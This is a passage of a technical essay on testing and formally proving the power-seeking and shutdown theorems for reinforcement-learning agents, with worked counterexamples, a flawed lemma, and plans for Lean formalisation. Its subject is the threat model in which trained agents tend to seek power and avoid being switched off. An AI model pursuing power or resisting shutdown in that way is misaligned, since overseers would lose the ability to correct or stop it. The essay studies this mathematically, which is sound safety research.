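This is a linear inequality, and the rewards for which the two courses tie form a flat surface. To cover a whole orbit, the program writes the same inequality for all $n!$ permutations of the rewards. These surfaces divide the space of rewards into finitely many regions, and every goal in a region produces the same votes. The program therefore only has to test one goal from each region and one from each piece of boundary, where ties occur.

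The program can rescale the rewards so that the highest is 1 and the lowest is 0, as with Tarsney's utilities. This leaves $n-2$ rewards free to vary.

With three states there is only one, $m$, and the check is short enough to do by hand. Suppose that left leads from Start to Off, where the robot stays, and right leads to a Room, where it can stay or go back to Start. Writing $r_S$, $r_O$ and $r_R$ for the three rewards, left is the only best action when

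$$r_O>r_R\qquad\text{and}\qquad(1+\gamma)\,r_O>\gamma\,r_S+r_R.$$

The first condition compares Off with staying in the Room, and the second compares it with walking back and forth. Off wins in both arrangements that give it the reward 1. It also wins when Start has 1, Off has $m$ and the Room has 0, provided that $m>\gamma/(1+\gamma)$. At $\gamma=0.9$ this boundary is at $9/19$, or about 0.47:

| Middle reward $m$ | Favour left | Favour right | Ties |
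|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Between 0 and 9/19 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 9/19 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Between 9/19 and 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first and last rows have three members because two of the rewards are equal. The five rows cover every goal except those that reward all states equally, and left doesn't beat right in any row. Proposition 6.9 of the 2021 paper predicts this, because swapping Off with the Room turns the course on the left into one of those on the right.

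The robot's original environment has three free numbers. Its 240 inequalities reduce to 60 different ones, and 60 planes cut three-dimensional space into at most 36,051 regions. At $\gamma=0.1$, a program that checked every region would find the orbit that favours Off by 32 to 28.

### Every discount rate, and chance

The three-state example is just as easy to check for all discount rates at once. As $\gamma$ goes from 0 to 1, the boundary $\gamma/(1+\gamma)$ moves from 0 to ½, so the order of the table's rows and the vote in each row stay the same. Right therefore never loses the vote for any $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

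Turner and colleagues show that a policy's value is, in general, a ratio of two polynomials in $\gamma$, each of degree at most the number of states. The denominators are positive for $\gamma<1$, so multiplying them out turns each comparison between policies into a polynomial inequality in $\gamma$ and the rewards. The surfaces where policies have equal value are then curved.

Trying a long list of discount rates doesn't solve this problem. For any one goal, the set of optimal policies changes only finitely often as $\gamma$ varies, and the bound in the 2021 paper allows at most 44 different sets for the robot's original environment. But the rates at which the set changes depend on the goal, so no finite list of rates covers all goals.

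The logician Alfred Tarski gave an exact algorithm that decides any statement built from polynomial equations and inequalities, with "for all" and "there exists" ranging over the real numbers. An orbit majority is such a statement for any fixed number of states, because the votes are counted over a finite list of permutations. The question is therefore decidable for each number of states, whereas the general question for infinite-horizon POMDPs is undecidable. However, the running time of the standard methods can grow doubly exponentially with the number of unknowns.

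Random transitions add many unknowns. Each of the $2n$ pairs of state and action needs $n-1$ free probabilities:

| States | Transition probabilities | Free rewards | Discount rate | Total unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 1 | 1 | 14 |
| 4 | 24 | 2 | 1 | 27 |
| 5 | 40 | 3 | 1 | 44 |

Restricting the probabilities to a grid of values reduces the computation a search needs. If every probability is 0, ½ or 1, there are 46,656 three-state environments, and with multiples of 0.1 there are about 83 billion. Any failure found on the grid is a real counterexample, but finding none does not rule out counterexamples between the grid points.

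### Goals drawn from a distribution

The orbits in the 2021 theorem can also consist of distributions over goals. A distribution can break the majority even when no single goal does, as the following example shows.

An agent chooses between two sets of lotteries, $A$ and $B$, over the outcomes $a$, $b$ and $c$. The entries are chances in ten:

| Option | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery in $A$ | 3 | 2 | 5 |
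| Second lottery in $A$ | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| First lottery in $B$ | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Second lottery in $B$ | 1 | 4 | 5 |

With utilities 1, $m$ and 0, $B$ is better in four of the six arrangements when $m$ is between ½ and ¾, and in three when $m$ is outside that range. The boundary cases produce ties but never a lead for $A$, so no single goal has an orbit that favours $A$.

Now choose one of the outcomes as special, and draw one of four goals with equal chances. In two of them the special outcome is worth 1 and the others are worth 0.1 and 0, in either order. In the other two it is worth 0 and the others are worth 1 and 0.9, in either order. Permuting the outcomes only changes which one is special, so the distribution's orbit has three members:

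| Special outcome | Probability that $A$ is best | Probability that $B$ is best |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0 | 1 |
| $b$ | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| $c$ | 3/4 | 1/4 |

This orbit favours $A$ by two to one. Here different goals need different permutations to reverse their votes for $A$. If a single permutation reversed every vote for $A$, as it does for an exact copy, it would work for any mixture of goals and the problem couldn't arise.

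A search can handle this with one more step. Each region supplies a list of votes, one for each permutation, and a distribution mixes these lists with weights that add up to 1. The program has to find out whether any weights leave more permutations in favour of $A$ than of $B$. This is a problem in linear arithmetic with either-or conditions. SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers are designed for such problems and look for values that satisfy a logical formula containing arithmetic. *Proving the Incompatibility of Efficiency and Strategyproofness via SMT Solving* (2016) applied one to voting rules that choose at random, where the unknowns are also probabilities, and showed that no rule could meet all the conditions at once. A crucial step was to find a set of voters' preferences small enough for the solver but large enough to force the contradiction.

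### Options that are almost alike

Turner and colleagues left "almost similar" outcomes to future work, and three outcomes are enough to test Turner's guess that a tiny change in the odds weakens the conclusions only slightly. Let $A$ give outcome $a$ for certain, and let $B$ give $b$ with probability 0.9 and $c$ with probability 0.1. The rewards are 10, 9.5 and 0:

| $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | Value of $A$ | Value of $B$ | Better |
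|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 0 | 10 | 8.55 | $A$ |
| 10 | 0 | 9.5 | 10 | 0.95 | $A$ |
| 9.5 | 10 | 0 | 9.5 | 9 | $A$ |
| 9.5 | 0 | 10 | 9.5 | 1 | $A$ |
| 0 | 10 | 9.5 | 0 | 9.95 | $B$ |
| 0 | 9.5 | 10 | 0 | 9.55 | $B$ |

$A$ wins four of the six rows. If $B$ gave $b$ for certain, $B$ would win the third row and the tally would be three to three, as the theorem requires for an exact copy.

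With rewards 1, $m$ and 0, $B$ wins four to two when $m$ is below 0.1, $A$ and $B$ tie when $m$ is between 0.1 and 0.9, and $A$ wins four to two when $m$ is above 0.9. If the chance of slipping to $c$ is $\varepsilon$ instead of 0.1, the boundaries are $\varepsilon$ and $1-\varepsilon$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ shrinks the region where the majority fails, but the region exists for every positive $\varepsilon$.

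Turner's guess is right for probabilities, at least in this example. If the rewards are independent and uniform, $m$ is uniform too, so one goal in ten has an orbit that favours $A$ and one in ten has an orbit that favours $B$. Overall, the two options are equally likely to be best.

One might hope that extra options would protect the majority. Suppose $B$ offers $k$ near-copies of $A$, each with its own main outcome and each with the same chance $\varepsilon$, at most ½, of slipping to $c$. With exact copies, the 2022 theorem would give $B$ a majority of $k$ to one. But one can choose rewards so close together at the top that each one's distance from the highest is less than $\varepsilon$ times the next one's distance. $A$ then wins whenever $c$ has a lower reward than $a$, which happens in half of the arrangements. It also wins when $c$ has the highest reward and $a$ the second highest.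 Its total share is

$$\frac12+\frac{1}{(k+1)(k+2)}.$$

With two near-copies and a slip of 0.1, $A$ gets 14 of the 24 arrangements of the rewards 1, 0.995, 0.91 and 0. It would get eight if the copies were exact. Even with a thousand near-copies, $A$ gets slightly more than half of the arrangements, so the guarantee disappears completely for some goals.

A repaired claim has to ignore goals that favour $A$ only narrowly. Suppose that $n$ permutations each turn $A$ into a set that matches part of $B$ if we move at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the probability in each lottery. Suppose also that each permutation is its own inverse and leaves unchanged the parts of $B$ that match the other permuted copies of $A$. Then, for an agent that chooses between $A$ and $B$ by expected reward, every orbit contains at least $n$ times as many goals that favour $B$ as goals that favour $A$ by more than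 $2\varepsilon\rho$, where $\rho$ is the gap between the highest and lowest rewards.

The proof adapts the one for exact copies:

1. Take a goal that favours $A$ by more than $2\varepsilon\rho$ and apply one of the permutations. $B$ is now worth at least what $A$ was worth before, less $\varepsilon\rho$.

2. $A$ is now worth at most what $B$ was worth before, plus $\varepsilon\rho$. The two errors together are smaller than the original lead, so $B$ is ahead.

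3. After the permutation, the part of $B$ that matches it is worth more than any of the other matching parts. Two different permutations therefore never produce the same goal.

In the table, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and $\rho$ is 10, so only leads of more than 2 count. $A$ has two such leads and $B$ wins two arrangements, which is exactly what the claim requires. Whether the repaired claim is useful depends on how often goals in practice have several outcomes almost tied for best.

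### From small environments to all environments

A search that finds no counterexample to a claim in any environment with up to five states doesn't rule out one with six. For example, one could claim that any state the agent can reach for certain and stay in is the best place to stay, judged by average reward, for at least a fifth of the goals in every orbit. This is true with at most five states, because each state has the highest reward in at least a fifth of the arrangements of the rewards in an orbit. It fails with six states in a row, where the agent can stay in each state or move on to the next. From the first state, the agent can end up in any of the six, and if their rewards all differ, each is best for only a sixth of the goals.

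Classifying graphs by computer has the same limit. *Classifying K-Geodetic Graphs Via Combinatorial Designs and Distance-regularity* (2026) notes that finding a pattern in every graph up to some size does not prove that it holds for all sizes. A general proof also needs a lemma that reduces any large counterexample to a small one.

The best model for this comes from voting theory. In *Computer-aided proofs of Arrow's and other impossibility theorems*, Tang and Lin (2009) gave a new proof of Kenneth Arrow's 1950 theorem about rules that combine voters' rankings of three or more alternatives into one group ranking. Arrow required that the group ranking place one alternative above another whenever every voter does, and that its order of any two alternatives depend only on how the voters order those two. He proved that only dictatorships, which always copy the same voter's ranking, meet both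 requirements.

Tang and Lin suppose that some larger election has a rule with both properties and no dictator, and shrink it in two ways:

- To remove an alternative, they put it at the bottom of everyone's ranking, apply the rule, and delete it from the result. They prove that for at least one choice of alternative the smaller rule still has no dictator, as long as three alternatives remain.

- To remove a voter, they make two voters always agree. They prove that for at least one pair the smaller rule still has no dictator, as long as two voters remain.

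Repeating these steps would produce a rule for two voters and three alternatives, so it is enough to show that no such rule exists. Three alternatives can be ranked in six ways, which gives 36 combinations of two voters' rankings and $6^{36}$ rules, or about $10^{28}$, too many to list. Tang and Lin built up rules one entry at a time and backtracked as soon as an entry broke a condition. In less than a second the program returned two rules, one for each possible dictator. As a second check, they wrote the conditions as a logical formula with 35,973 variables and 106,354 clauses. A SAT solver, which looks for true-or-false values that satisfy such a formula, showed in under a second that no such values exist.

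The small case also suggested a new theorem. When Tang and Lin dropped the condition about unanimous preferences, only 94 of the $6^{36}$ rules remained. Two were dictatorships, two always reversed one voter's ranking, and the other 90 produced at most two different group rankings. They generalised this pattern to elections of any size and proved it using similar lemmas.

*Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory* (2014) replaced the separate lemmas with a single theorem covering a class of conditions. Any contradiction that a SAT solver finds in a small case then holds for all larger ones, and the search produced 84 impossibility theorems. *Automated Reasoning in Social Choice Theory* (2014) is less favorable to the method, noting that some of the existing proofs by induction are more insightful than the computed ones. The small case can also be too large to compute.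 *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting* (2022) shows that one of its theorems can't be proved from elections with fewer than 11 voters, which makes a direct SAT search infeasible.

In decision processes, the search can skip every environment with a state that the agent can't reach from the start. If the members of an orbit are grouped by the reward that state receives, each group is an orbit of the environment without the state, and the votes are the same. So if the majority holds in every smaller orbit, it also holds in the larger one.

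Removing a state that the agent can reach is harder. Deleting a state that the agent only passes through, such as Countdown, brings every later state one step closer and so changes the discounting. Merging two states forces them to have the same reward, which is true for few members of an orbit. If an extension of the theorems has no reduction for reachable states, a search could find no counterexample at any feasible size and the extension would still be an open question.

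### Searches guided by AI

Beyond about six states, a program can't try every possibility and has to guess where a counterexample might be. AI systems became good at this in 2026. *GPT, the Counterexample Machine* (Sra, 2026) collects more than 15 counterexamples that Sra found with GPT Pro over 12 months, in combinatorics, number theory, analysis and other fields. He says he concentrated on refutations because a single counterexample is enough to refute a claim, while a proof has to cover every case.

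Theory can make the search much easier. *Goemans's Unsplittable-Flow Conjecture* (2026) concerns a conjecture about routing goods through a network without splitting any shipment. One counterexample, on a network with seven points, was already known. The researchers worked out exact conditions for a counterexample on that network, which reduced a search over fractional flows to one over three whole numbers. They gave this analysis to ChatGPT, which returned six more counterexamples after about 25 minutes.

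The same approach suits the near-copies. Once we know that the majority fails when the highest rewards are close together, a search needs to vary only the order and spacing of a few rewards.

A system can also look for a proof and a counterexample at the same time. *Pierce-Birkhoff conjecture is false* (2026) refuted a conjecture about continuous functions made of polynomial pieces, using several AI agents built on GPT and Claude models. The work began by trying to extend known positive results while also running an open-ended search for a counterexample. One agent assigned the others to proof attempts, counterexample searches and reviews, and changed direction as results came in. With extensions of the power-seeking theorems, it is similarly often unclear whether to expect a proof or a failure.

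Checking a proposed counterexample would take little effort. It consists of an environment, a discount rate and a list of rewards, all written as fractions, and with six states a program has only 720 arrangements to evaluate exactly. It is harder to make sure that the counterexample refutes the original claim. Sra accepts one only if the claim was already public, the counterexample keeps every hypothesis and quantifier, and others can verify it independently. He mentions a reported AI disproof of the Connes rigidity conjecture, which allegedly fails because the system used a mathematical object that the conjecture excludes. The 2023 shutdown theorem needs the same care, and anyone searching for further failures of it must first decide what "highest expected reward" means.

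## Proving the extensions with a proof assistant

A search can refute an extension of the power-seeking theorems, but proving one for environments of every size takes a general argument, which a proof assistant can check. In Lean, which was used for the largest machine-checked proofs of 2026, a user writes definitions, a statement and a proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel verifies every step. Most Lean projects build on Mathlib, a community library of definitions and theorems. Behnke, Kilian and Gattinger, who verified a planning algorithm in *A∗ with hmax Definitely Finds Optimal Plans*, explain that once a proof is verified, readers need to check only that the statement and its definitions express what the authors meant.

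As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a Lean version of the 2021 theorem. The best place to start a formal version would be the counting argument, because it is the easiest part and the other parts rely on it.

### The counting theorem

Theorem 3.6 of *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* doesn't mention decision processes at all. Let $G$ be the group of permutations, $\Theta$ the set of allowed parameter settings, and $f_A(\theta)$ and $f_B(\theta)$ two numbers for each setting, such as the probabilities of ending in $A$ and in $B$. For a setting $\theta$, let $V_A(\theta)$ be the allowed settings in its orbit with $f_A>f_B$, and $V_B(\theta)$ those with $f_B>f_A$. The theorem assumes that for every $\theta$ in $\Theta$ there are $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_n$ in $G$ such that

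$$\phi_i\cdot\theta'\in V_B(\theta)\quad\text{for all } i \text{ and all }\theta'\in V_A(\theta),$$

$$\phi_i\cdot\theta'\neq\phi_j\cdot\theta''\quad\text{for all } i\neq j\text{ and all }\theta',\theta''\in V_A(\theta).$$

The conclusion is that $n\,|V_A(\theta)|\le|V_B(\theta)|$ for every $\theta$ in $\Theta$.

Mathlib already has permutations, group actions and orbits, as well as the two facts about permutations and finite sets that the proof uses. The whole proof would probably take a few dozen lines.

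Writing the statement out clarifies some details that can be vague in prose. For example, the permutations may differ from one orbit to the next, because "for every $\theta$" comes before "there are".

A formal proof also needs a rule for counting ties. For the Pac-Man satisficer, the claim that at least two thirds of settings favour survival holds if ties count towards survival, as in the paper's Lemma B.3, but fails if they count for neither side.

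The proof also works for any finite group in place of the full set of permutations, which helps in formalizing the 2023 shutdown theorem. In that theorem, the agent collects the terminal state's reward only once, but an MDP never stops. A formal version could add a state called Done, which follows the terminal state and gives a reward of 0 forever. Swaps must then leave Done fixed. The permutations that do so form a smaller group, and the counting theorem applies to it unchanged.

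### Decisions based on expected utility

Theorem A.13, which covers rules that depend only on expected utility, relies on several lemmas, one of which, Lemma B.7, is false as stated. The lemma gives conditions that are supposed to guarantee an $n$-fold majority for $B$. One condition is that if a setting favours $A$, then $A$'s value there is at most the value of some part of $B$ after the permutation. The proof also applies this condition to the permuted setting without first showing that the permuted setting favours $A$.

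The following counterexample isn't in the paper. An agent has two settings, and the only permutation swaps them. The values could come from a test of whether a set contains an optimal option, which $A$ and $B$ can both pass:

| Setting | Value of $A$ | Value of $B$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |

All the conditions of the lemma hold for $n=1$, with the whole of $B$ as the relevant part. But setting 1 favours $A$ and no setting favours $B$, so $B$ has no majority, and Lean would not have accepted the original proof of Lemma B.7. Requiring the condition at every setting, whether or not it favours $A$, repairs the lemma. The proof of Theorem A.13 already establishes this stronger condition in Lemma B.9, so the theorem is unaffected.

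The definition of these decision rules causes a different problem. Turner and Tadepalli describe a rule as a function of the collection of expected utilities on offer, repeats included. Mathlib's type for such collections, the multiset, holds only finitely many elements, whereas an agent with no time limit can have infinitely many options. The proof, however, uses only two properties of the rule:

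- Permuting the options and the utilities together doesn't change the agent's choice probabilities.
- Adding options to a set never lowers the probability that the agent picks something from it.

A formal theorem could assume these two properties directly, which would also cover a satisficer when no option meets its threshold. The paper assigns every set a probability of 0 in that case, so the probabilities don't add up to 1, but both properties still hold.

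*From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) formalises in Lean the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which derives expected utility from axioms about preferences between lotteries. Tarsney's results could build on it, provided their formal version takes "interior" relative to the set of lotteries.

### Average reward and the limit

The shutdown result needs finite MDPs and a limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) defines finite Markov chains and MDPs in Lean and proves that Q-learning and linear temporal difference learning converge with probability 1. Earlier work in two other proof assistants, Coq and Isabelle, covers methods such as value iteration, but Lean can't use those proofs directly.

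Zhang's accompanying library, *RL Theory in Lean*, proves that a Markov chain has exactly one stationary distribution, which is a distribution that a further step leaves unchanged. The proof assumes that every state can eventually reach every other and that the chain is aperiodic, meaning its returns to a state aren't limited to multiples of some fixed number of steps greater than one. An environment with an off switch violates the first assumption because the robot can't leave Off. In the robot's environment, every mixture of Off, Red and Blue is stationary, so stationarity alone doesn't determine where a robot that starts at Start ends up. The library's list of main results doesn't include any on average-reward optimality.

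The missing limit has a short proof that works for every finite chain. Let $P$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under a fixed policy, and let

$$N_\gamma=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^tP^t=(1-\gamma)(I-\gamma P)^{-1}.$$

Each row of $N_\gamma$ is a visit distribution, rescaled to sum to 1.

1. If $Px=x$, then $N_\gamma x=x$ for every $\gamma$.

2. Multiplying out gives $N_\gamma(I-P)=\tfrac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}(I-N_\gamma)$. The entries of $N_\gamma$ lie between 0 and 1, so the right-hand side goes to 0 as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Hence $N_\gamma x$ goes to 0 for every $x$ of the form $(I-P)y$.

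3. A vector of both kinds must be 0, because $N_\gamma x$ equals $x$ and also goes to 0. By the rank–nullity theorem of linear algebra, every vector is then the sum of one vector of each kind, so $N_\gamma x$ has a limit for every $x$.

The rows of the limit are the recurrent state distributions of the 2021 paper. Mathlib contains the necessary linear algebra. Once the limit is proved to exist, the shutdown corollary for single reward functions follows from one swap and the counting theorem. Goals drawn from a distribution take more work, because one must show that the relevant probabilities are well defined. Turner and Tadepalli note that this step accounts for most of the length of their proof for the seven decision rules.

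Lean gives every expression a value, and it sets division by zero to 0. Entered as written, the 2021 formula for POWER, with its factor of $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$, therefore equals 0 for every state at $\gamma=0$ and $\gamma=1$. A claim that one state has at least as much POWER as another would then reduce to $0\ge0$, and Lean would accept a proof of it. The intended values at both ends are limits. The formula averages $V_R^*(s,\gamma)-R(s)$, which equals $\gamma$ times the best expected value at the next step, so cancelling the $\gamma$ removes the problem at 0. At 1, the definition has to state the limit explicitly.

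Reachability needs definitions too. Mathlib has directed graphs, but Behnke and colleagues had to define paths through them. In a random environment, the definition must also specify whether the agent can reach a state with certainty or just with nonzero probability. The shutdown corollary requires that the agent can reach both swapped states with certainty. The assumption missing from the 2023 theorem must rule out even a small chance of getting from a training state to one of the swapped states.

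Trying to formalize the 2023 theorem in Lean would have exposed that gap. The argument moves a permuted goal back into the training-compatible set, and Lean would have required a proof that the swap leaves every training choice optimal. The stated assumptions are not enough to prove this.

### The open extensions

The remaining extensions differ in how much of the work is already done:

| Extension | What Lean's libraries supply | What someone still has to settle |
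|---|---|---|
| Near-copies, ignoring narrow preferences | Vectors, permutations, finite sums | Very little, because a short proof exists |
| Partial observation, fixed number of steps | Finite lists and sums | Whether goals concern the final state or the whole history |
| The repaired 2023 shutdown theorem | Finite MDPs, discounted sums | The meaning of "highest expected reward", and how agents break ties |
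| Q-learning after a finite time | Convergence of Q-learning | What to do about tied goals |
| Partial observation, no time limit | Probabilities over infinite histories | An expected-utility theorem for infinitely many options |
| Patient agents take resources from others | Very little | What counts as a resource, and as a loss to someone else |

Partial observation is easier to formalise than it looks. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026) points out that Mathlib's construction of probabilities over infinite paths already lets each step depend on the entire history. The paper's results for a fixed number of steps need no measure theory, because one can state them over finite lists of actions and observations. The finite-horizon argument for power-seeking should not need it either, for the same reason.

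The Q-learning extension would give a machine-checked result about an agent that learns. Q-learning keeps a table of estimated values for each action in each state, which it updates from experience. Suppose the robot is in the environment with Countdown, the discount rate is below 1, and no goal in the orbit makes the two actions at Start equally good. For each goal, the estimates converge to the true values, so the probability that the trained robot prefers the better action approaches 1. By the earlier argument for a single orbit without ties, the 2021 majority for the Hall holds for the trained robot after some finite amount of training.

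A robot that learns from one continuous run could enter Off and never visit the other states again. Independent samples avoid this problem as long as they cover every state and action, and Zhang's library also proves convergence for them. The amount of training needed would still depend on the orbit, for the same reason as for value iteration.

### What AI provers did in 2026

Zhang began with no knowledge of Lean and finished the project in three months of part-time work, with help from Gemini and ChatGPT. In November 2025, Zhang judged that language models couldn't have done it with little or no human help, because they couldn't reliably translate statements into Lean or design a framework of definitions.

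AI systems soon took on far larger projects. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of its Claude agents wrote the proof in 11 days, with only occasional high-level instructions from a researcher. It has 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib, and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of theorem statements and stores the proofs separately.

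In October, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages. Dozens of agents directed by Axiom's staff wrote 43.1 million lines in 24 days. They found 34 noteworthy departures from the published record that needed fixing, the largest in an argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem. The false lemma in the 2022 power-seeking paper is a similar but much smaller fault.

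Two smaller projects give a better idea of the effort that the power-seeking theorems would take:

- *Optimal strategies in the all-heads coin game* (2026) comes with a Lean proof of all its results, including a definition of the optimal value of a sequential game. Most of it, about 3,700 lines, came from work with Claude Opus 4.7, with the paper's author as guide and reviewer.

- In an experiment that Anthropic describes, agents running on three personal subscriptions formalised Vinogradov's theorem, which concerns writing odd numbers as sums of three primes, in three days.

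The counting theorem, the expected-utility result and the average-reward corollary are all much easier than Vinogradov's theorem. Proving them in Lean now takes modest effort, as does proving any extension in the table that already has a precise statement and a proof on paper. An AI prover could also attempt the extensions that have no proof, if someone states them precisely.

That is harder for the conjectures about finite training, better training methods and resources, because their terms are still vague. AI systems can propose definitions, as the Claude agents did for the intermediate concepts in the Fermat proof, but people would have to decide whether the definitions capture the original idea.

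### Checking the statement

In the Fermat project, a program confirmed that Claude's proof established exactly the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem already in Mathlib. A power-seeking project would lack this check because Mathlib has no agreed definition of POWER to compare with.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives examples of what can go wrong. A natural-looking Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and $0^3+0^3=0^3$. OpenAI released Lean code for 290 of its mathematical results in October, and in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For a paper on Lech's conjecture, a 1960 problem in algebra, the code proves a corollary instead. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the main theorem, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with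 Lean code could easily assume it did.

The statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena post reports that its writer hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, because a list with a wrong group in it would probably make the theorem false. A successful proof wouldn't give the same reassurance about the definition of POWER, because the most likely mistake there makes every comparison trivially true.

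A better check is to have Lean evaluate cases that people have worked out by hand, such as the POWER of Off and the Hall under uniform rewards, or the number of reward arrangements that favour each. The file should also contain proofs of the known counterexamples, such as the detour through the Lounge, so that Lean reports an error if a definition rules them out.

Readers should also be able to find the definitions easily. The project described in *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research* (2026) has 7,985 lines of Lean, but it keeps the definitions and its 14 main statements in a separate layer without proofs. A power-seeking library organised this way might need only a few pages of definitions, which a reader who knows the 2021 paper could check in an afternoon.

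Errors in the proof checker are a smaller worry than badly chosen definitions. Lean's kernel had a soundness bug, which could let it accept a false theorem, and Lean's developers described the bug in August 2026. A second, independent checker reduces this risk but doesn't help if a definition is badly chosen.

### Trained agents and the premise of the theorem

Even a perfect formal statement has the form "if a decision procedure is retargetable, then most settings in every orbit favour $B$". Lean can verify that implication for every procedure at once, but the result applies to a particular AI system only if permuting that system's training settings would change its behaviour in the required way.

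For Q-learning in a small environment, the premise can itself be proved, because the whole learning algorithm fits in a short definition. One could in principle define the training of a large neural network just as exactly, but proving how the network behaves under permuted rewards would require a theory of what it learns from its data. Nobody has such a theory, so the evidence for the premise has to come from training runs.

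Formalisation also can't settle whether reward is the right thing to permute. A Lean proof of the 2021 theorem would confirm the mathematics, which Turner never doubted, but it would not answer the objection in his 2023 note on *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*.
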